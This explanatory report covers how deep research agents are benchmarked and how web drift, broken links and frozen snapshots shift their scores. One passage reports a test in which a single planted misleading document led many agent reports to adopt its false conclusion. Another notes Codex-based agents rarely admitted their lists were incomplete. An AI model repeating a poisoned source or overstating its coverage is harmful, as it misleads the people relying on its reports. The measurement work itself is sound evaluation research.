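# Evaluating deep research agents on a changing web

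## What is a deep research agent, and what must a test of one measure?

A deep research agent is an AI system that searches, reads and reasons over many steps and returns a report or answer with citations. Google launched one in late 2024, OpenAI followed in February 2025, and Perplexity and xAI did so soon after. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) describes the tool as useful for people who work in finance, science, policy and engineering, and for shoppers making expensive purchases. The tool took 5 to 30 minutes to produce a report, and OpenAI estimated that the same work would take a person many hours. To compare such agents, researchers build benchmarks, which are sets of tasks, each with a method of scoring the result.

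### From a request to a report

Suppose a maker of electric bicycles asks an agent for a report on the battery safety rules now in force in every country where it sells its bicycles. The agent is a language model with a few tools. It first plans which countries, authorities and kinds of rule to cover, and then it searches. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the tools to three: a search, which returns a ranked list of titles, addresses and short extracts; a fetch, which returns the text of one page; and a stop command, which ends the gathering.

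The agent opens a regulator's page, finds that an amendment has replaced part of the rule, and adds a search for the amendment to its plan. The next link is dead. Another page blocks automated visitors, so the agent has to look for the same rule elsewhere. After many such steps, the model writes the report and attaches a citation to each finding.

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop more formally. At every step the agent has a state, made up of its plan, the evidence so far and its working notes. It uses this state to choose one of five actions (plan, search, read, analyse or synthesise), and the result updates the state for the next step. The review *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) reports that commercial and open systems increasingly share this design, though they differ in speed and citation style.

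*Information-Seeking Agents in the Wild* (Dammu, 2026) compares the loop to "berrypicking", Marcia Bates's model of how people search, in which they collect useful pieces one at a time and change the question along the way. One difference that matters for testing is that a person who searches also learns which sources to trust and which first assumptions were wrong, while the reader of an agent's report may get only the final text.

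An agent can write a fluent report even when its research was poor. Yu and colleagues describe agents that rely on extracts from search results without opening the pages, stop too early, ignore a conflict between two sources, or fill a gap from the model's memory.

### Short answers, lists and open-ended reports

The easiest tasks to grade have one short answer. *K-BrowseComp* (2026) is a benchmark of questions about Korea whose answers are hard to find by direct search but easy to check. Its annotators had to write questions with a single answer that does not change over time, so grading only requires matching a name or a number.

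In list-building tasks, the agent must find every item that meets some conditions. In one example from *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), it must list all countries with 1 to 2 million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunization rate of at least 85%, according to World Bank data for 2023. These tasks still have an answer key, but the agent must also decide when to stop searching, because failing to find another country does not prove that there is none. Agents remain weak at exhaustive search. *MExAS* (Wolfson, 2026) tested them on it in fixed document collections in law, medicine, programming and fact-checking. The best agent, running on Claude Opus 5.5, scored 64.4% on the F1 measure explained below. Agents built on OpenAI's Codex rarely acknowledged that their lists might be incomplete, even when they had reviewed less than half of the collection.

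The battery report belongs to neither group because it is an open-ended task. *From Simple QA to Deep Research* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a task has no single good answer and no single way of reaching one. Two competent lawyers would write the bicycle maker different reports. One might organize the report by country and the other by type of hazard, and one might spend a page on pending changes that the other covers in a footnote. Using either report as the answer key for the other would penalize sound choices and give no credit for a true and useful point missing from the key.

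A benchmark's designers can remove the openness. In *DR³-Eval*, Xie, Xiong and colleagues (2026) started with documents they had already checked and wrote each request from them, so that it would have one well-defined solution. They rejected 105 of 280 candidate tasks for having several plausible readings or no unique solution path, and another 75 for being too easy. The remaining 100 are easier to grade fairly, but they lack much of the ambiguity of ordinary requests.

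### LiveDRBench's definition

Length is a poor test of whether something counts as deep research, since a model can write ten pages without looking anything up. Java, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Deep Research*, the paper that introduced the benchmark LiveDRBench, define the task by the work behind the answer. A request qualifies if it has both:

- high search intensity, meaning that the answer depends on a large number of separate pieces of information, typically 20 or more paragraphs reached through at least 10 searches;
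- high reasoning intensity, meaning that finding, processing or combining those pieces takes non-trivial thought, which they set at more than ten minutes for an expert who has a search engine and does not already know the answer.

Listing the papers that a conference accepted takes too little reasoning to count as deep research, and reading a material's properties from one given paper takes too little search. Finding every Oscar-winning film that was adapted from a book by a woman and runs 80 to 95 minutes takes enough of both. Java and colleagues concede that the thresholds are partly subjective. Whether a task qualifies also depends on what the web contains. If somebody publishes a page listing exactly those films, the same task is no longer deep research.

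Java and colleagues then split the work in two. The agent first establishes claims, each with supporting subclaims such as the source document, and then writes a report from them. LiveDRBench scores only the claims, because Java and colleagues see finding them as the defining part of the task and judging prose as a separate, more subjective problem. Scoring only the claims is far more objective, but it leaves out things a paying reader cares about. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark of expert reports, classes LiveDRBench among tests of partial abilities, which do not establish the overall quality of a report. That seems right, and it is compatible with how Java and colleagues describe what they measure.

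### Precision, recall and F1

Say that ten battery rules really apply to the bicycle maker. The agent lists eight, of which six are right. Precision is the share of the listed items that are correct, 6/8 = 0.75. Recall is the share of the correct items that the agent listed, 6/10 = 0.60. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

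The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so an agent can't get a high score by padding its list. An agent that listed 30 rules, including all ten real ones, would have perfect recall, a precision of 0.33 and an F1 of 0.50.

LiveDRBench also scores subclaims. If each rule has two, the date it took effect and its official source, a correct rule earns 1 point with both right, 0.5 with one and 0 with neither, because an answer without valid support may come from memory or luck. If three of the agent's six correct rules have both details right, two have one and the last has none, the total is 4 points. Precision drops to 4/8, recall to 4/10 and F1 to 0.44. A strict variant uses the lowest claim score instead of the average, so one wrong rule reduces the result to zero.

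The subclaims made a large difference to the scores. On questions that asked for a material with given properties and the paper describing it, OpenAI's 2025 system had an F1 of 0.735 for the papers alone and 0.504 for the materials alone, but 0.314 when both had to be right. Across all 100 tasks it scored 0.55, compared with 0.33 for Perplexity's system and 0.24 for Google's. Java and colleagues also read every claim the systems produced and added the correct ones that were missing from their key. Without that step, a system could lose points for correct claims.

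Much of the shortfall came from searches the systems never made. Java, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) compared each system's queries with the minimal set a task required, in slides for a conference talk also titled *Characterizing Deep Research*. OpenAI's system covered 66% of that set, Perplexity's 52% and Google's 47%. All these systems date from 2025, and newer ones may well search more thoroughly.

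### What a test may measure

F1 over claims measures both correctness (whether the statements are true) and coverage (whether the report contains what it should). In a long report, the two need separate attention. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) note in *DRBench Pro* that fact-checking can catch an unsupported statement but cannot penalize an omission, so a report of three true sentences would pass. In their test of coverage, the best of 16 agents, Claude Opus 5, scored 57%.

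Citation support is a separate measure of whether the cited page says what the report claims it says. A report can pass this check and still be wrong if the page itself is wrong. Zhu and colleagues added a single misleading document to the material that agents could retrieve. The share of reports that adopted its false conclusion rose from 0% to 54.7% on average, and it made little difference whether the document appeared near the top or the bottom of the search results.

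The next quality is currency, or whether the report describes the situation on the day of the request. A report can quote a repealed battery rule accurately, with a working link to an official page, and still mislead the bicycle maker. A test may also look at how well the report weighs and connects its evidence, and at how readable it is. The last quality is efficiency, or how much money, time and computing the agent uses. For this reason, Chen, Faria and colleagues plot accuracy against the price per question in *DR Tulu 2*. By their measure, a small open model performed about as well as general models nearly 100 times its size.

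Assessing most of these qualities in an open-ended report takes many small judgments. A rubric is a list of separately judged criteria for one task, often weighted. One criterion for the battery report might be that it gives the date from which the amended rule applies. The criteria specify what a good report must contain, but the agent chooses its order and wording. An AI judge is a language model that decides whether a report meets a criterion or whether a source supports a claim. Evaluators use AI judges mostly because of the number of verdicts needed. Huang and colleagues have 44,102 criteria and 16 agents, which requires more than 700,000 verdicts.

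Researchers then have to check the AI judge against human graders, and raw agreement overstates its reliability because some agreement happens by chance. Suppose a human and an AI judge each mark 80 of 100 criteria as met, and they give the same verdict on 80 of the 100. Two graders assigning verdicts at random in those proportions would agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa measures the agreement beyond chance as a share of the maximum possible: (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. Huang and colleagues instead report a Macro-F1 of 0.893 for their judge, which is the average of the F1 scores for each type of verdict and isn't directly comparable with kappa.

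A closed-book control runs the same model on the same task without search to show how much it answers from memory. If the score barely drops without search, the task did not test research. Memory can also reduce accuracy. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Ganguly (2026) gave models passages containing the right answer, along with their own earlier wrong closed-book answer. For Nemotron, an open-weight model, including a confident wrong answer cut accuracy by 16 percentage points.

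### Benchmarks with nearly the same name

Several benchmarks in this field have such similar names that a score is hard to interpret without knowing who made the benchmark. Deep Research Bench (FutureSearch, 2025) consists of web research tasks run on saved pages. DeepResearch Bench (Du et al., 2025) consists of 100 report-writing tasks. DRBench (ServiceNow) combines simulated company files with the public web, whereas DRBench Pro (Zhejiang University and Tencent) has no company files and measures coverage against Wikipedia. Even specialists mix up the names, as in a comparison table by Xie and colleagues that prints the name of FutureSearch's benchmark beside a citation of Du et al.

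### Repeatable tests of a changing world

In a live-web evaluation, agents search the web as it is on the day of the run. This suits the bicycle maker, who wants today's rules. But researchers comparing an agent from June with one from December want both to face the same task, evidence and grading. Pages, facts, search rankings and access all change between runs, so a difference in scores may come from this content drift as well as from the agents. *ScholarGym* (2026) cites earlier work in which failures often came from blocked pages and timeouts rather than from the model.

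The alternative is a frozen-web evaluation, in which agents can read only a snapshot, a set of pages saved at a known time. Xie and colleagues argue that fixed collections give stable results but often leave out the outdated and biased pages that real research has to deal with. The setting can also change scores substantially. In Huang and colleagues' test, the model Qwen3.8 Max scored 37% with its maker's own web search and 48% with a fixed copy of Wikipedia. The gap cannot be attributed to drift alone, because the two set-ups also differed in tools and workflow, and the scoring criteria came from Wikipedia. It does show that a score depends on the model's tools, workflow and sources as well as the model itself. A snapshot alone doesn't make a run repeatable, because repeating a run also requires records of it. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined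 24 systems that automate parts of scientific research and found that only 38% had released the random seeds or step-by-step traces needed to repeat a run.

Question writers can also avoid the problem by choosing facts that don't change, as *K-BrowseComp* does, or by tying questions to a date or a fixed source, as Gupta and colleagues do. But this excludes the requests for which people most need a search. If a regulator amends the battery rule on a Wednesday, agents tested on Tuesday and Thursday should give different answers, and an answer key from either day will mark one of those answers wrong. With a snapshot from Tuesday, both agents search the same pages, but the old rule is now the correct answer in the key, and the test cannot show whether either agent would have noticed the amendment.

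## How quickly does the web change, and what does that do to scores?

The amended battery rule is only one way a task can change between two runs. There are five kinds of content drift. Some make the task harder or easier for the agent, while others don't affect its work but mislead whoever scores it.

| Kind of drift | Example for the battery report | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| The fact changes | A regulator tightens a charging limit | Wrong score: a fixed answer key penalizes the current answer and rewards the outdated one |
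| A page changes or vanishes | A ministry redesigns its site and drops its old guidance | Harder task, or a wrong score if the page disappears after the agent has cited it |
| A new page publishes the worked-out answer | A trade association posts a table of battery rules for every country | Easier task |
| Search ranking changes | The official notice falls from the first page of results to the fourth | Harder or easier, depending on which pages rise |
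| Access changes | A standards body adds a paywall or starts to block automated visitors | Harder task, or a wrong score if the checker cannot open a page that the agent read |

Adding a date to a question, as Gupta and colleagues do, keeps the answer key correct when facts change, but the evidence may still become harder to find. If an agency overwrites last year's figure with this year's, a question about last year becomes harder. *VistaHop* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of long searches involving images, treats newly indexed pages and changes in ranking and availability as noise that may add difficulty without invalidating the test. That seems too generous, because a newly indexed page can also contain the answer.

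Pages vanish often enough to matter for citation checks. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the links in reports that ten models and agents had written for DeepResearch Bench (Du et al.). For each dead link, they looked for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, to show that the page had once existed. They classed links without a copy as invented, although the archive is incomplete and some of those pages may have been real. In the reports of OpenAI's 2025 agent, 10.1% of links were dead, and about two thirds of those pointed to pages that had once existed. For Google's agent, 18.5% of links were dead, and most of those were classed as invented. A checker that treats all dead links alike would penalize OpenAI's agent for linking to real pages that have disappeared.

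When a page disappears, its information often survives elsewhere. In *Still Fresh?*, Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues (2026) took 203 questions from programmers about LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, and searched for answers in snapshots of ten code repositories from October 2024 and October 2025. LangChain's main repository shrank by 67% between the two dates, but the later collection still fully supported answers to 202 of the questions, because related projects had come to cover the same material. An agent that knew only the old address would fail, but searching again would probably find the answer.

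New pages can reach AI search services within a day. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers published 27 articles, some about invented products and concepts, and queried ten services daily for 15 days. One service, Qwen, cited articles on two of the topics on the first day. After the researchers deleted all the articles, some services kept citing them, probably from cached copies. If someone posted the answer to a benchmark question, agents might find it within a day, and deleting the post might not immediately stop them from finding it.

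Rao and colleagues also checked 168,021 links from answers to experts' questions. Depending on the model, 6.6% to 17.0% of the links returned the error code that sites use to refuse a visitor. In an audit, 99.7% of these pages opened in a real browser. Rao and colleagues did not count these links as dead, but a cruder checker would have marked them as broken citations.

### Telling drift from noise

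Search results look very unstable over a few months. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) reports the results of running the same queries twice, about two months apart, in the summer of 2025. The two sets of links overlapped by 45% for ordinary Google results and by 18% for Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above them. Overlap here is the number of links in both sets divided by the number of distinct links across the two, so two lists of ten links would share about six at 45% and about three at 18%. The topics covered hardly changed.

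Drift does not explain all of this. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) reports that the sources AI search services cited on one day and the next overlapped by 34% to 42% on average, on the same measure. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* also tested questions that allow only yes, no or mixed as an answer. With the models' randomness turned down wherever a service allowed it, 9% to 27% of the verdicts changed within five minutes. After 24 hours the range was 10% to 28%, so almost all of the instability appeared within the first five minutes.

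To detect drift, a researcher needs several runs at each date. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) covers 90 days of citations by ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. Some pages of a website attract more citations than others, and within a two-week window 63% to 67% of that variation was repeatable. Windows two weeks apart shared 40% of the variation for ChatGPT, 47% for Gemini and 22% for Perplexity. For windows ten weeks apart, the figures were 14%, 29% and 0%. The drop from the within-window figure is a fair measure of drift, at least for these services, which run shorter searches than a deep research agent does.

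### The same outputs scored a month later

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EverydayBench*, directly measured how much drift degrades an agent's finished work. (They are not the team that made DRBench Pro.) Their benchmark has 77 tasks from eight areas of everyday life and work, such as shopping, travel and research. The tasks have no fixed answers, but each has success criteria, 7.6 on average, that the designers set before any agent ran. In one task, the agent must find one to three studio rentals. Any properties are acceptable if the agent calculates the costs correctly, keeps them under the user's limits and cites listing pages that support the rents and move-in dates.

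Software first checks whatever it can test mechanically, such as the arithmetic and the file format. An AI judge then opens the live pages that the agent cited and decides whether they support the agent's claims. Finally, the judge uses these findings to score each part of the output from 1 to 5 against a rubric. Huang, Wang and colleagues compared this judge with human annotators. A run passes if its weighted total reaches 85% and no part scores below 3. Of 1,771 runs, 32.30% passed. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 shared the top pass rate, 54.55%.

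For the drift experiment, Huang, Wang and colleagues saved one set of outputs for all 77 tasks and had the judge score it three times. The mean score fell from 68.98% to 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30. The outputs were the same each time, so the agents cannot have caused the 7.6-point drop. Inconsistent scoring by the judge is also an unlikely cause, because when it graded one saved run five times with the evidence held fixed, the totals stayed between 85.52% and 86.26%.

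Huang, Wang and colleagues tested whether the loss arose partly because the tasks had become harder to research on the web. They ran three agents twice, 30 days apart, and had the judge score the new outputs promptly each time. These scores showed no systematic decline. When the judge checks an output soon after the agent's search, both see the same current information, such as today's rent. So the tasks stayed about as hard as before, while the old outputs lost their support on the web.

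The experiment cannot show why scores fell by 7.6 points when judging was delayed. A landlord may have raised a rent, so that a claim about it is now false. Or a site may have started to block the judge, in which case the claim may still be true. EverydayBench records an unreachable page as "unverified" rather than as a factual error, but the judge sees that finding and may lower the score. If Huang, Wang and colleagues had saved the cited pages on the day of the run, they could have separated these cases. Without those copies, the drop measures the effect of judging late, not the share of claims that became false.

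That drop is large compared with the differences between good agents. If a laboratory judged one agent's outputs on the day they were produced and an equally good agent's outputs a month later, the second agent could score about 7.6 points lower. A pass mark can magnify the effect. Across the 19 configurations on the main leaderboard, 31.72% of runs passed at the 85% cutoff, but only 18.39% would have passed at 90%. A delay that took five points off every run would cut the pass rate by about 13 percentage points.

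### Repeating recorded tool calls

In *DynamicMCPBench*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) measured drift in individual tool calls. Their benchmark tests agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to outside tools and data. They recorded successful runs on live MCP servers and later re-executed 246 of them call by call, without a model. Of the 938 calls that completed, 33% returned exactly the same result as before, and 67% succeeded but returned something different. Only 0.4% failed because an interface had changed or the data had gone, so a maintainer who watched only for error messages would miss nearly all of the drift.

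The share of calls that gave identical results varied widely by type of source. It was 90% for developer tools, perhaps because their content carries version numbers and people seldom rewrite it. It was 58% for financial data, 25% for government statistics and 19% for science and health, where many calls search for scholarly sources. Some of these samples are small (29 calls for developer tools, 47 for science and health), and law and compliance made up 46% of all calls, so that field strongly affects the overall figure.

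The 33% applies to tool servers, not web pages. Many of these servers are meant to supply live data, such as weather forecasts, which should change from week to week. "Identical" is also a strict standard, since a result can change without changing the answer to the user's question. On the other hand, Kamiński and colleagues excluded 320 calls that failed for no clear reason. If all of those were permanent failures, up to 26% of calls were broken.

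Kamiński and colleagues decided against scoring agents on the live servers. Instead, they replay the recorded results to every model. RetroSearch, the store of saved pages behind Deep Research Bench (FutureSearch), does much the same for web searches.

### Repairing expired tasks

Tasks in a live benchmark gradually become impossible if nobody maintains them. *WebForge* (2026) cites an earlier finding that 12% of the tasks sampled from Mind2Web, a benchmark for web agents, expired within a year. Evaluators must repair or drop such tasks, and their choices can affect scores as much as the changes to the web did.

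WebVoyager, the best-documented case, has 643 tasks on 15 live websites. Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) audited all the tasks in *Emergence WebVoyager* and found that more than 75 contained fixed dates, such as a request for a hotel in Bali from January 1 to 4, 2024. Agent-E's developers moved the dates eight months forward, while many other teams did not explain what they had done about the dates. The choice of new date also matters, because an agent may have to click through a booking calendar month by month to reach a distant one.

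Other teams removed tasks or made them easier. The Browser Use team dropped 55 as "impossible", though Akkil and colleagues judged many of them merely difficult. OpenAI and Google each dropped an undisclosed number. The Skyvern team made some tasks easier, for example by accepting a chocolate chip cookie recipe with 4.5 stars where the original task required five.

Browser Use reported an 89% success rate, or about 523 successes, on the 588 tasks that remained after 55 were dropped. If the agent had failed all 55, its rate on the full set would have been 81%. A later version of Agent-E scored 81.2% on all 643 tasks, so in that worst case Browser Use's eight-point lead would come entirely from the choice of tasks.

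Evaluators also disagreed about how to handle access to websites. Amazon and the Cambridge Dictionary now sometimes show visitors a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs. Two teams counted these blocks as failures, and the rest did not say how they scored them. Most teams also did not report where they ran their agents, although sites such as ESPN vary their layout by country.

Akkil and colleagues wrote a revised set of 535 tasks, in which a script fills in dates a fixed number of days ahead. OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator completed 68.6% of them, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported for WebVoyager. Drift and bad repairs may explain some of that gap, but the revised set also leaves out many easy tasks, and an agent fails a task if it finds the answer on the wrong website.

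### When rankings change

If every agent loses the same number of points, the scores fall but the ranking stays the same. Two agents swap places only if the leader's loss exceeds its rival's by more than its original lead.

Both things happened in LongEval, a shared test of search systems over time. *LongEval at CLEF 2025* (Cancellieri, El-Ebshihy and colleagues, 2025) reports on systems from 19 teams. These were search engines, not research agents, but each was tested on a series of dated snapshots, which makes the comparison unusually clean. For web search, the teams built their systems on data from June 2022 to February 2023, and the organizers tested them on monthly snapshots from March to August 2023. The score, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the most relevant documents come near the top of the first ten results.

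To compare two rankings, Cancellieri and colleagues used Kendall's tau. It takes every possible pair of systems and subtracts the share that changed order from the share that kept it:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

Tau is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For web search, it was 0.930 between March and May and 0.893 between March and August. Ignoring ties, about 95% of pairs therefore kept their order from March to August, even though nearly all the scores had fallen.

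Even so, the top places changed. In March, team RACOON's system had the best score, 0.546, and team RISE's scored 0.487. By August, RACOON's score had fallen by 0.178 to 0.368, while RISE's had fallen by only 0.106 to 0.381, which put RISE ahead of RACOON. Systems that relied on past data about which results users found relevant seem to have lost the most. One such baseline lost 29% of its score, while a plain keyword search lost 10%.

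In LongEval's scholarly search task, Kendall's tau between the system rankings was only 0.500 for snapshots taken around December 2024 and in January 2025, so about a quarter of the pairs of systems swapped order. Changes in the documents may not be the main reason, because most of the queries were new in the second snapshot and the relevance judgments, which come from users' clicks, also changed.

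Kuissi and colleagues compared 14 retrieval models (91 pairs) on the same questions in 2024 and 2025, and found that the stability of the ranking depended on the measure. Only one pair changed order when the models were ranked by the share of relevant documents found among the first 50 results (tau 0.978), but 14 pairs did when they were ranked by how many of the key facts the first 20 results covered (tau 0.692). Coverage of key facts is closer to what a research report needs, so the second result is more relevant here.

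A redesign can reverse a ranking even if no fact changes. In *TIMEWARP*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) built six versions of three simulated websites, in styles from the early web to the present, and kept the tasks and data the same. When two small models worked from labelled screenshots, Gemma-3 12B beat Qwen-3 VL 8B on the three oldest designs and lost to it on the other three. When they read the page's code, Qwen won on all six. Research agents that mostly read text are probably less affected, but an agent that operates search forms and menus by sight could do worse after a redesign.

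There is less evidence for deep research agents. Huang, Wang and colleagues ran three agents twice, and the agents ranked in the same order by average score both times, though three agents can finish in only six different orders. On individual tasks, 299 of 342 comparisons between agents (87.4%) had the same result both times. Some of the other 43 must have changed because of ordinary run-to-run noise.

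Drift should therefore mostly shift all scores together when agents face the same tasks in the same week and the judge grades them promptly. The ranking may be wrong when evaluators compare scores from different months or from differently repaired task sets. It may also be wrong for agents tested on the same day if one agent's search provider can open sites that block another's. In these cases, a small lead is weak evidence that one agent is better, because the agents were tested under different conditions.

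## What happens when agents are tested on a frozen copy of the web?

A frozen copy of the web removes most of these differences in conditions, and agents can still find a notice that a ministry has since deleted. But they can find only what the copy includes, and it is hard to save enough of the web for an open-ended search.

### Deep Research Bench (FutureSearch)

FutureSearch, a company that uses AI to do research for clients, built an early and well-documented test of this kind. *Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which had 89 tasks of eight types, with answers worked out by skilled people. About 40% of the tasks came from FutureSearch's client work, and the team invented about 35%. In the rest, the agent has to reproduce published research while the benchmark blocks the page that contains it.

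| Task type | What the agent must do | Tasks | Scoring | Saved pages per task (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find Number | Find a reliable published figure, such as the number of recalls of medical devices | 18 | All or nothing | 15,284 |
| Find Dataset | Find the datasets that answer a question | 12 | Recall | 20,627 |
| Find Original Source | Trace a claim to the place where it first appeared | 11 | All or nothing | 38,518 |
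| Validate Claim | Estimate the probability that a claim is true | 12 | Closeness to human analysts' estimate | 9,993 |
| Derive Number | Work out an unpublished figure from published ones | 10 | All or nothing | 17,042 |
| Gather Evidence | Find the key evidence on a question | 9 | Recall | 110,946 |
| Populate Reference Class | List everything that fits a description, such as working satellites hit by accidental collisions | 10 | F1 or recall | 15,940 |
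| Compile Dataset | Build a table with given columns | 7 | F1 or recall | 15,233 |

To score on a Find Number task, the agent must give the right number, quote a passage that supports it, and take it from a source at least as reliable as the one behind the reference answer. On tasks scored by recall, Bosse and colleagues usually limit how many items the agent can list, to prevent padding. For example, a task about a company's current projects might allow 15 items and require the three most prominent.

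Validate Claim has its own formula:

score = 1 − |agent's probability − analysts' probability| / max(analysts' probability, 1 − analysts' probability)

If the analysts think a claim is 20% likely to be true and the agent answers 60%, the score is 1 − 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Bosse and colleagues admit that an agent with better judgment than the analysts would lose points under this scoring.

None of the eight task types requires a written report, so the benchmark, like LiveDRBench, measures what an agent can find and work out but not how well it writes.

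### How a RetroSearch query works

Bosse and colleagues saved the pages for each task when they created it. An automated routine first searched for background on the subject, used the results to generate search strategies, and expanded each strategy into further searches. For a task on the most notable cybersecurity incidents between 2015 and 2024, the strategies included looking for major ransomware attacks and for annual security reports. The routine then downloaded the pages that all these searches found. Bosse and colleagues chose not to use an agent for this, because the collection might then have favored agents that search in a similar way.

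During the test, the agent's searches go to RetroSearch, which imitates Google. Each query takes five steps:

1. RetroSearch runs the query as a live Google search, through a commercial service called Serper.
2. It looks for each result in its store of saved pages and in other archives, mainly Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages.
3. It removes every result for which it has no saved copy.
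4. A small language model writes a new extract for each remaining result, using the beginning of the saved text.
5. RetroSearch returns the list in Google's usual format.

When the agent opens a result, it gets the saved text. It can also open pages that the routine saved for other tasks, as long as they fall within the same time window.

### Why the freeze is only partial

RetroSearch freezes the pages, but their order still comes from the live search in the first step. Suppose the official notice of the battery amendment was on the fourth page of Google's results in June, and wide press coverage moved it to the first page by December. An agent tested in December would find the notice more easily, although the saved text had not changed.

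Bosse and colleagues acknowledged this leak in 2025 but assumed it was small and did nothing to prevent it. Search rankings reflect later events even when the pages are old. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a search for "Yamal" restricted to the first half of 2022. The top five results included a discussion of the footballer Lamine Yamal, who was then 14 and known only to visitors of a Barcelona fans' forum.

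More recent tests suggest that freezing content is easier than freezing rankings. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave engineering agents a commercial search service that returns the web as of a chosen date. In tests of that service, searches returned none of 1,100 items created after the chosen dates. But its rankings slightly favored research papers and software packages that became prominent later, about as much as live search does.

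The leak matters most in forecasting, where a hint about the outcome can give away the answer. In ordinary research tasks, the larger problem is probably that conditions change between runs. RetroSearch removes results that appeared after the crawl because it has no saved copy of them. If a live search returns ten results, but three are new and one was never saved, the agent sees six. Unless FutureSearch keeps adding pages, the lists should get shorter as live searches return more new results, and the same agent may score lower in a later year.

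Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, avoid both problems in their own archive. They rank documents using only the text collected before the chosen date, so a query always returns the same list, which RetroSearch does not guarantee.

### The same agents on live and saved pages

In 2025, Bosse and colleagues ran agents based on 11 models both on the live web and on RetroSearch. Each agent had the same search tool and page-reading tool, and could take at most 50 actions per task. The models are now old, but the comparison is still the most direct evidence of how RetroSearch changes scores.

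| Model | Live web | Saved pages | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.51 | 0.46 | −0.05 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 0.49 | 0.44 | −0.05 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, non-thinking | 0.48 | 0.39 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.45 | 0.46 | +0.01 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.42 | 0.40 | −0.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, non-thinking | 0.41 | 0.34 | −0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 0.40 | 0.36 | −0.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.31 | 0.30 | −0.01 |
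| Mistral Small | 0.30 | 0.27 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.27 | 0.23 | −0.04 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.20 | 0.24 | +0.04 |

Nine of the 11 models scored lower on the saved copy than on the live web. Across all 11, the average drop was about 0.03, or 8% of the average live score. Missing pages are a likely cause. Bosse and colleagues collected all the results within two months, so they expected the live web to have changed little since the copy was saved.

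Spearman's rank correlation, which has the same scale as Kendall's tau, shows how well the order held up. With d as the difference between a model's two ranks and n as the number of models:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − 6 × 16.5 / (11 × 120) ≈ 0.92

Bosse and colleagues conclude that agents perform comparably in the two settings, at least in their relative rankings. That is fair for telling strong models from weak ones, since the same five models are the top five in both. The order among those five is much less stable. Of their ten pairs, six kept their order, three reversed and one became a tie. The high correlation across all 11 models comes largely from the wide gap between the best and the worst, which almost any reasonable test would detect.

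Each agent attempted each task only twice in each setting, so some of the reshuffling must be noise, and the data are not enough to establish that RetroSearch favors particular models. Even so, the reshuffling shows that a lead of 0.03 on saved pages is poor evidence of a lead on the live web.

Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison with eight newer models and also found a small loss with the frozen copy and a few changes in the models' ranking. The models forecast the answers to 287 yes-or-no questions as of July 1, 2026, about events that have since been decided. They searched either an archive of about 20 million news pages and 684 Wikipedia articles, or the live web, with an AI reviewer that withheld any page containing information from after that date. Always answering 50% scores 50, and perfect forecasts score 100. All eight models did slightly better with live search, averaging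 56.5 against 55.7 with the archive, and 24 of the 28 pairs of models kept their order.

### The June 2026 leaderboard

FutureSearch has since expanded the benchmark to 169 tasks. On its leaderboard, last updated on June 10, 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 at high reasoning effort has the top score, 0.553. Epoch AI's *DeepResearchBench* page takes its scores from this leaderboard, although the page's name is closer to that of DeepResearch Bench (Du et al.).

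These scores are not directly comparable with those in the 2025 table. FutureSearch (2025) said in a blog post that it had changed some tasks and the agent's design between the paper and the leaderboard. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.46 on saved pages in the paper and 0.415 on the leaderboard.

A perfect score is probably out of reach. Bosse and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a flawless agent would score about 0.8, because some reference answers are subjective or wrong and the AI judges make mistakes. They thought a smart generalist with ample time would reach that level. If the estimate held for the larger set of tasks, the best agent in June 2026 would have reached about 69% of the attainable score. But the estimate was a rough impression of the original 89 tasks, and any essential page missing from the store would lower the attainable score further.

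Several newer models score below older ones. At high effort, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 0.502, compared with 0.553 for Opus 4.6. At low effort, GPT-5.4 scores 0.351, compared with 0.496 for the original GPT-5. GPT-5's scores at four levels of effort all lie between 0.481 and 0.496 and don't consistently rise or fall with effort, so gaps of one or two hundredths probably mean little. At least the gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5 is too large to dismiss as noise.

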